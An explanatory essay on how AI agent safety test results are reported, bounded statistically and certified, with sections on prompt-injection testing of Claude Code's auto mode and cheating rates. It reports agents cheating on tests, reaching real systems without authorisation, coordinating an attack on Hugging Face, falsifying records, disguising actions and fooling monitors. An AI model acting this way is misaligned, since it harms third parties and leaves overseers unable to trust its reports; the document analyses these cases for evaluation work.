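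When the team presented its results, two business analysts called them useful within minutes. Performance metrics came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customer accounts. The analysts were impressed by a list of the features that mattered most to the models, which matched what they already believed about the business. One of them asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten, and the project manager replied that the business might already be handling it well. That may have been true, but the list can't count as evidence against the models if people take expected features as confirmation and explain missing ones as findings about the business. The analysts did agree to a pilot, which could provide such evidence.

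In another project, a data scientist had to predict whether loan applicants had a credit score above 500, a threshold that mattered to lenders. Some records gave only a range, often 476 to 525, so nobody knew which side of the threshold those applicants were on. He deleted all the records with that range. They were the hardest cases to judge, and new applicants would still include such people. Of the remaining applicants whom the model placed above 500, 76% belonged there. If the deleted group had made up a fifth of the applicants placed above 500, and only half of them had belonged there, the figure would have fallen to about 71%.

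The business team received slides with the numbers and a short note about the technique. A project manager on that team recalled feeling that they were being asked "do you like these numbers?" rather than evaluating the model. They did not like the numbers, and because they had no explanation, they were unwilling to run even a pilot. People who receive a result without context may therefore reject it as well as over-trust it.

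Across the company they studied, Passi and Jackson saw staff break down and debate disappointing numbers, but often take good ones at face value and pass them on. A team with the same habit would scrutinize an attack success rate of 20% and accept one of 2%, although a faulty scorer could produce either. The company's staff also documented their code much more than they documented decisions such as how to prepare the data. The fieldwork dates from 2017 and concerned predictions about customers, so it can't show how common these habits are in safety testing today.

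Specialists also drop qualifications when they cite results. In a careful paper, Van der Maden and colleagues, who study evaluation, write that the Microsoft teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original paper, 76.6% is the share of respondents who mentioned manual effort, and 36.3% is attached to the complaint that teams lack proper mechanisms. Van der Maden and colleagues also write that 77% of the people in the 2022 survey evaluated systems primarily to report results in papers, though for those people it was only one goal among several. They copied all three numbers correctly but changed the description of what was counted.

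### From the business team to the buyer

There is less evidence about what happens to results after they leave the team. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* provides some from a survey, in which 22 of the 24 people who answered the question said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. A customer's request may be why a team tests at all, but such demand also affects the form of the results. One respondent wanted toolkits to produce reports for colleagues and "scorecards" for customers and investors. Another found complicated metrics hard to explain to business stakeholders, who wanted something intuitive.

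The think-aloud sessions in the same study show why simple displays appeal to people. One participant was uncomfortable with a toolkit because they couldn't see how it worked, and felt more at ease after seeing its dashboard. Others thought good visualisations would help them persuade their leaders to adopt the tools. A dashboard can make a result easier to understand, but it can also make people comfortable with a result they don't yet understand.

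Now suppose that the online shop decides to sell its agent to other retailers. The test result might travel as follows.

| Who | What they write | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | On 3 March, 6 of 300 planted instructions led this version of the agent to pay a refund. One run. Data leaks not tested. | |
| Manager | Attack success rate 2%, limit 5% | The number of emails, the single run, the untested data leaks |
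| Sales staff | Blocks 98% of attacks | The kind of attack, the date, the version |
| Buyer | The agent is protected against attacks | The remaining failures |

Nobody in this example has to lie for the claim to change. The manager's slide has room for one line, and the sales writer only subtracts 2 from 100. But the claim now covers attacks in general instead of refunds caused by planted instructions, and it omits the uncertainty about the 2%. If the engineer had also deleted some emails because the right response was unclear, as the data scientist did with the loan applicants, the deletion might not appear even in the first row.

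The test date matters because the product keeps changing. One manager at Microsoft said that after a change of model or prompt, "you have to go through everything again." Only 29.6% of that survey's respondents had used automated evaluations that ran on a schedule. If the shop's supplier replaces the underlying model in April, the engineer will probably know that the March result is out of date, but a buyer who reads "blocks 98% of attacks" in September has no way to tell.

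The first step in the table resembles what Passi and Jackson observed, though their analysts did not work with safety tests. The later steps are inference, because none of these studies followed a result to a sales team or a customer. A request for scorecards shows only that somebody wanted a simpler document to hand over. Some companies may well attach the full test report to every sale, and at others a cautious lawyer may remove the claim.

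### What recurs with agents

Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that several of these patterns continue as companies adopt agents. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, spoke to 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. At seven companies, the most advanced use in regular production was an AI assistant. At four, it was agents that carried out limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and at one it was several agents working together.

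All four companies with task agents required a person to verify the work, and one that had to meet safety regulations required two people for code review. Automated tests caught particular faults in the code but could not establish that an agent had done what its users intended. The product teams had much the same difficulty with groundedness and relevance, where the part that was easy to automate was only some of what mattered. Reviewers were also becoming a bottleneck as agents produced more work.

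One participant in a safety-related field said people who want to use a tool need to know "the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". Such a buyer would learn more from the shop's six failures than from the 98%. Participants also raised the problem of dates and versions. Companies need the same version of the model to reproduce an earlier result, so those that used outside suppliers had to worry about whether their contracts would keep old versions available.

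Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers stop checking the tool's output. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in security operations centres, which monitor computer networks for attacks. Most of the tools they discussed were assistants rather than agents, though one company already used a language model to automate part of its response to suspicious logins. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks the researchers presented. A manager predicted that people would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it "again and again". A few participants admitted that they already didn't always check a model's output.

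For the shop, suppose 2% of planted instructions get past the agent, and a reviewer who looks at every refund catches 90% of the ones that do. Then 0.2% of planted instructions would lead to a payment. If the reviewer starts to skip half the refunds at random, that figure rises to 1.1%, although the agent and its 2% test score have not changed. A claim that relies on human review therefore needs evidence about what the reviewers do as well as about the agent.

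Thurner and colleagues also found that almost all their interviewees mentioned one safeguard, having a model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, which can reduce errors, but only one reported using it. Many felt pressure from competitors to adopt language models despite their doubts, and one engineer said, "There's no turning back now." Both studies rely on what practitioners told researchers, and the second recruited people who already had experience with language models.

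Neither study examined how test results reach managers, sales staff or buyers. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports finding no earlier interview study of practitioners who build agents for software engineering. A score for an agent is probably even harder to act on than a score for a chatbot, because each extra step or tool can cause a failure, but these studies did not test that. A researcher could find out where caveats are dropped by comparing the test log, the manager's slides, the sales page and the answers on a buyer's procurement form for the same agent, though companies would have to hand over documents that might embarrass them.

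## What a passed agent test covers

A good safety score for a model doesn't carry over to an agent built on it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. A model may refuse to write a phishing email in a chat but follow the instructions in one it reads while it controls a refund tool. A chat test without the refund tool could not reveal that failure.

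The same model can also give very different results in different agent setups. In a 2026 test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts in Full Access mode and 5.83% in the more restrictive Auto-review mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Both modes used GPT-5.6 Sol and faced the same attacks, so each percentage describes the model in that mode, not the model alone.

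An agent's test result also depends on the instructions it was given. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But for four models, stricter instructions increased cheating. A team that replaces its model therefore can't assume that the instructions it tested with the old one will still work.

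An agent may also behave differently when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tests one agent therefore has little evidence about how 50 will behave when run together.

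### What has to match

In March, the online shop's engineer tested one version of the agent with 300 emails, and 2% of the planted instructions led to a refund. The table lists changes that could make the agent's current use differ from that test.

| What must match | A change at the shop | What it does to the March result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates the model | The 2% may rise or fall |
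| Instructions | A manager adds "keep customers happy" | The agent may pay doubtful claims more readily |
| Tools | The agent can now change delivery addresses | None of the 300 emails tried to misuse this tool |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from £100 to £1,000 | Each failure can cost ten times as much |
| Data | The agent starts reading attached files | Planted instructions can arrive by an untested route |
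| Users | The shop opens in Poland | Nobody tested emails in Polish |
| Attackers | Fraudsters study the agent's replies and adapt | The 300 emails no longer resemble real attacks |

The March result still accurately describes the agent that the engineer tested, but the shop now needs a reason to apply it to a different one. Simple arithmetic can account for the higher refund limit. If 1,000 planted instructions arrive in a year and 2% succeed, the shop could lose up to £2,000 under the old limit and £20,000 under the new one, though the attack success rate is the same. A new model means running the test emails again. The new delivery tool needs new test items, because the existing emails don't test it.

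An update that improves a safety tool overall can still leave some customers worse off, because the tool may miss attacks it used to catch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

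Many companies test agents under too few conditions, according to practitioners quoted in TechTarget's *AI agent security*. Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent said that many teams test how an agent performs when everything goes smoothly, but far fewer test it with ambiguous instructions or failing tools. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, advised companies to evaluate the full agent system. These are opinions, not survey results, but they fit what product teams told interviewers about their own testing.

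### No failures in 720 attempts

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several Claude Code plans. Its evidence included a test it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

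A rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a test with no failures would have been less than 5% likely. For large n, where n is the number of test runs, the bound is close to 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally.

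| What counts as an independent trial | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | 0.4% |
| Only every scenario | 72 | 4.1% |

The bounds differ by a factor of ten because ten runs of one scenario may provide much less evidence than ten separate attacks. A model that resists a particular trick once will probably resist it again. The right bound is likely to be between the two rows. For example, if the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the standard correction would divide the 720 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5, giving the equivalent of about 131 independent trials and a bound of 2.3%. Claude's results can't show what the correlation was because every run ended the same way.

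Repeating the same 72 scenarios more times would do little to lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, so testers would need a much larger collection of attacks.

None of these bounds covers attacks outside the set. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results, so no reported model faced attacks optimised against it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real attacker can practise on the model a company uses. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about the vulnerability of coding agents, wanted more independent confirmation of the result. Later that August an outside researcher successfully attacked auto mode, as Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The 0.00% can still be accurate for the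 720 attempts.

Anthropic disclosed that the test conditions also differed from normal use. Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for both companies' agents and did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. It used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic noted that this could change them.

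### What auto mode added

Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks on the Claude models with the permission checks switched off. The attacks then succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. A fall from two successes to none could easily be due to chance. The test is therefore good evidence that the models themselves resisted these 72 attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode made them safer. For Codex, the fall from 19.03% to 5.83% is unlikely to be due to chance, even if only the 72 scenarios count as independent.

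Anthropic's other tests of auto mode produced quite different numbers.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' planted instructions | Attempts that succeeded against the whole agent | 0% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after the improvements | Attacks that the classifier missed | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Commands that auto mode let through | 11% |
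| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged | Sessions with a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested | 2.4% |

These results are compatible because they come from different conditions. In the planted-instruction test, the model could refuse before the classifier had anything to block. In the test with paid testers, a dangerous command was already waiting for approval, so only the classifier could stop it. Apollo Research designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The 2.4% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because it covers only sessions already flagged as suspicious. A company could truthfully cite any of the four results to support a claim of being "tested for safety".

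### Eight runs in a row

An average success rate can make an agent sound more dependable than it is. Suppose the shop's agent handles a claim correctly 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that it handles eight in a row correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe two metrics for repeated runs. The first, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts, and they consider it better suited to critical uses. The second, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once. For the shop's agent, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate eight solutions, test them and keep one that works, but not for refunds, because the other seven attempts would also move money.

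The 43% figure is correct only if every claim is equally hard. An agent that always gets nine out of ten kinds of claim right and always gets the tenth wrong also averages 90%, but if each claim is repeated eight times, it will get all eight right for 90% of claims. This agent would be easier to manage, because the shop could send the difficult kind of claim to a person. Testers have to repeat each task and report the results for each one to tell the two agents apart.

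Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, the more favourable bound on the auto mode test, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads email from anybody may well face that many attempts.

### When testers were wrong about the test

All this arithmetic assumes that the testers know what they tested. In 2026, leading AI companies discovered several times that they didn't.

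Anthropic regularly gives its models hacking exercises in which they must find secret information on a simulated network. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had noticed.

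The review was incomplete because the AI agents searching the records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling material for outside investigators, and they included a fourth incident, from January. The error had therefore affected tests for about six months before anyone noticed. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as severe.

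In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Its pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this severe.

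OpenAI had a larger failure that July. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

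Other assumptions about the test were wrong. Some tasks were impossible, though ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. About 7% of the agents' records that METR examined were false in places. The agents had found a way to disguise some of their actions, though only on a small scale. They also believed the scorer would check how they got each answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so an agent could have passed by cheating. METR's account also has limits. The investigators had too many records to read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

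The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake in tests that same month. It deliberately gave agents internet access, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, but some of its instructions wrongly led agents to think they could not finish the exercise within the rules. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. According to TechTarget, these actions came from only 10 runs, so the share of runs with an unauthorised action was 8%, not 16% (19 divided by 122). The faulty instructions don't explain all of these actions, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to finish properly.

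All these tests left out some of the safeguards that come with released models, so the incidents don't show how often a customer's agent would do such things. They are still evidence that a statement like "the test environment was isolated" needs checking. Anthropic says it should have validated every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the tests as they ran.

A faulty environment can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the shop's engineer used a test account that had no permission to pay refunds. No planted instruction could succeed, so the attack success rate would be 0%. The engineer could catch this by including a few legitimate claims that the agent should pay and checking whether any of those refunds go through.

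### Cheating from 0.8% to 62.8%

Public comparisons of agents have started to cover cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task where an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

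The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. It keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so very different behavior can produce the same score. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A model would get that score if it cheated in 8% of runs of every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. If one of those two resembled a deployer's own work, the average would be badly misleading, so deployers should ask for results by scenario.

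Gray Swan chose its 25 scenarios to reveal cheating, not at random, so even a perfect score would not put an upper limit on how often a model cheats on a particular company's tasks. If the scenarios were a random sample of all the work that agents do, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of situations, by the same formula as before.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is still large enough that a deployer choosing between those two models for similar work has good reason to prefer the first. Differences of a few points deserve less weight. A model's name is also a poor guide to its score. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days before Neon's, scored 18.6%. If a company tests an agent on one model and then deploys it on another from the same family, the agent's cheating rate could more than double, or halve.

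Cheating rates from different organisations are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran 475 tests on each model and found cheating rates such as 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The tests covered hacking skills, and AISI counted as cheating any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

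Cheating also affects what a pass means. Under the ordinary instructions in Kouremetis's experiment, the models passed 41.5% of the hacking exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of the skill the exercises were meant to measure.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In recent experiments, Anthropic found something closer to the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model will behave better during a test and make the results too optimistic.

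After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules, and had an AI auditor put several models through it. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of the real incidents, took such an action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model's written reasoning had indicated that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

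This doesn't show that the models do serious harm only when they think nobody can get hurt. During the real incident, Mythos 5 also wrote, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief may therefore have been partly an excuse for continuing, much as the shop's agent might give an innocent reason for a refund.

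A test that relies on a model's answers about its own conduct could also give different results depending on who appears to be reading them. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

The percentages from the simulation don't transfer directly to real use. The models were right that the exercise was fake, the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent meets an impossible task with unclear rules. The rate of bad behaviour in ordinary work could be far lower. If future models learn to behave well whenever they detect a test, tests would instead understate that rate. Anthropic regards building tests representative of deployed behaviour as an open research problem.

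One way around the problem is to study real work, where agents have no artificial exercise to recognise. Selena Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. This method finds failures only after they have happened, and the rates apply only to the kinds of users and projects in the data.

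### What well-designed tests establish

One confirmed failure proves that an agent can fail that way, whatever the true failure rate is. The shop's engineer can study the six emails that led to refunds, change the agent and test it on new emails that nobody used while making the change. Apollo Research's second set of attacks served this purpose for auto mode, and it is much better evidence of general improvement than rerunning the original attacks would have been.

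Agent tests, like model benchmarks, are good for comparing options under the same conditions. A developer who uses Claude Code has to choose between approving actions personally and leaving most of the checking to auto mode. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Still, developers would have to refuse several times as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode. This comparison is more useful for the developer's choice than a rate of 0.00%, though it doesn't show that auto mode is safe.

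Records of real failures make particularly useful test material. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and changed nothing else, the monitor flagged about 50%. One incident is too little to estimate how often the monitor would fail in general, but the comparison identified a specific weakness for Anthropic to fix.

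## Audits, certificates and assurance theatre

Few buyers see an agent's test records. They usually see something shorter, such as a statement that a red team attacked the agent, an auditor's report or a certificate. They have to trust that somebody competent examined the right thing and would have objected to a bad result. Assurance is evidence and checking meant to give someone else justified confidence in a system, but outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from assurance theatre.

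### Telling theatre from evidence

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003), for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He later defended some of them. Electronic tags on newborn babies do little to prevent abduction from hospitals, which is very rare, but they calm parents who fear it far more than the risk warrants. That defence holds only if people are more afraid than they should be. A retailer may be right to hesitate to let an AI agent pay refunds, and false reassurance could lead it to drop checks it needs.

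In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a less deliberate kind of theatre, which can arise without anyone intending to deceive. As auditing spread through British public life, auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and organisations learned to produce whatever auditors could check. A hospital could then pass an audit because its paperwork was in order, even though no auditor had watched anyone treat a patient.

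Three questions help to tell theatre from honest but partial evidence.

- Could the check have failed? The online shop's test couldn't if the engineer ran it with an account that has no permission to pay refunds.
- Would a failure have changed the decision? If the shop has announced a launch date and nobody has the authority to move it, a bad result may change nothing.
- Can an outsider see what the testers examined? If the shop publishes only the word "passed", a buyer can't answer the other two questions.

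A company's private tests may find a fault and delay a launch without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Such tests aren't theatre, because they can change what the company does, but buyers can't rely on results they don't see.

The value of a pass depends on how often faulty agents also pass. Suppose half the agents on the market have a serious fault. If a check catches 80% of the faulty agents and passes all the sound ones, 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%, of the passing agents have the fault. If it catches only 10% of the faulty agents, the share is 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%, which is close to the 50% expected with no check. The certificate could look identical in both cases. One way to test the check is to give the checkers an agent with a known fault, such as an old version of the shop's agent that obeyed most planted instructions, and see whether they notice.

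### Red-teaming as assurance

Red teams attack a system, or try to provoke bad behaviour from it, to find its weaknesses. Policymakers took up the idea quickly. A 2023 US presidential order, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines six publicly reported exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

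Each of the six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. However, none of them led to a decision not to release the model.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds because the cases came from searches for reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a model after a bad result has little reason to publicise it. Developers also proposed or made changes to reduce the harms, so an exercise may have altered the product without stopping the launch. But they often gave no details, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether a problem had gone away.

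The word "red-teaming" also covered very different amounts of work. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the reports described work that lasted six or seven months before release. People with little time tended to choose attacks that succeeded easily, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In one of those, they released all 38,961 attacks, which other researchers could then use on other models.

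Feffer and colleagues also warn that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicting interests. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but usually can't enforce it. The researchers accept that companies may use red-teaming well behind closed doors, but argue that offering it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater."

Practice has changed since then. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Microsoft's red team published in 2025, describes testing whole products, not only models, with attacks that imitate real ones. For the shop, that would mean attacking the agent with its refund tool connected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that red teaming still focuses on technical flaws in models and in general-purpose systems built on them. A team with a broader brief might ask whether anyone at the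 shop reviews large refunds, or whether fraudsters could exploit its returns policy.

The 2026 tests of Claude Code's auto mode compare well with the six earlier cases. Anthropic published the results and their limits. Readers can also see that a failure changed the product, because Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research got past it. But Anthropic commissioned some of the tests and decided what to publish, and readers have to trust that a bad enough result would have delayed the launch.

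External assessors don't always provide an independent view. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes assessors who apply their own methods from those who add to a developer's capacity for internal testing. The second group can find more faults but may share the developer's blind spots. The Forum also acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, so a developer that wants an independent assessment may have few assessors to choose from.

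### What the certificates cover

Companies that sell AI agents may show buyers a certificate, a controls report or a set of test results. In most cases the company pays for its own examination.

| Check | What somebody examines | Does anyone test the agent's behaviour? | Who usually pays | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews | Not as a condition of the certificate | The company | Usually three years, with yearly follow-up audits |
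| SOC 2 report | A service company's general controls, such as who can reach customer data | Not for risks specific to agents | The company | It covers a past date or period, and buyers often expect a new one each year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls on a particular agent, plus technical tests | Yes, at least every three months | The vendor | 12 months, if the tests continue |
| Technical evaluation | What one version of an agent did in particular tasks or attacks | Yes | The developer, a buyer or a public body | Until the agent, its use or the attacks change |

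ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. If the shop were certified, an auditor would have confirmed, for example, that somebody is responsible for assessing the agent's risks and that the shop reviews them. The agent could still follow an instruction in an email to pay a refund. This is close to what Power described, because the auditor examines the system of control and not the refunds. The certificate does provide evidence about management, and a well-managed company is probably more likely to notice the refunds and stop them.

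In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, following rules set by the American accountants' professional body. The report can support a claim that only authorised staff can read customer records, but it would not normally show what an AI agent does when an outsider requests those records by email. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks such as planted instructions fall outside the scope of SOC 2.

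AIUC-1 addresses those risks directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 release, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to an international body of financial regulators, lists requirements for data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and misuse. At least every three months, outside experts must test for harmful answers, invented information and unauthorised use of tools, among other things. AIUC-1 also requires adversarial testing, including planted instructions, at least as often.

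AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, an example that also applies to the shop. The shop would show that its agent can use only approved tools, has limits on its payments and logs each tool call. An outside tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control in this example, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a person approves a certified agent's refunds.

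The requirements set no maximum attack success rate for an agent, so a buyer has to ask what result counted as good enough. The rules on changes leave similar room for judgement. They give a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. If the success rate of attacks on the shop's agent doubled from 2% to 4%, the share of attacks the agent resisted would fall only from 98% to 96%. Whether the shop treated this as a large change would depend on which number it tracked.

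### Who has an interest in a pass

Accredited audit firms examine a vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. Audit firms want repeat business, and he reports that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

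AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The audit firm Schellman, writing on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, describes AIUC's team working with the vendor to fix gaps before AIUC tests the agent. Fixing faults before a test is a good way to make the agent safer, but it means that a low failure rate at the end is weak evidence of how strict the test is, and that AIUC grades work it helped to do.

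The firms that describe the certificate to buyers have a financial interest in it too. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises "credible, independent evidence", and BSI sells the audit of operational controls. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains the certificate's value for customer service, and Fin sells customer service agents. Schellman also earns money from AIUC-1 audits. These interests don't make their descriptions wrong, but buyers should look for evidence from somebody who doesn't profit from the certificate.

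AIUC answers that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk." Safer agents could get better terms, and AIUC would lose money if agents it had certified caused expensive harm. Zeltser offers rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as the closest precedent. Those agencies took fees from the companies they rated, but they did not insure anyone against inaccurate ratings.

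The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. Suppose passing a weak agent earns AIUC $50,000 and raises expected claims by $100,000. AIUC loses money if it bears all the claims, but makes money if partner insurers bear more than half of them. In July 2025 AIUC was already working with insurance partners, which it didn't name. Insurance also gives little protection against harms that the policy excludes or that nobody traces to the agent.

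AIUC discloses its commercial interest and writes that assurance doesn't guarantee safety. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". If a testing method misses a weakness, every agent that passes may have it.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine automated tools that help them choose whom to hire or promote every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

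The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. In the earlier hiring example, group B's impact ratio was 0.4. None of the three duties requires an employer to reach a particular ratio or to stop using a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A poor result could embarrass an employer, and job applicants could use it in a complaint.

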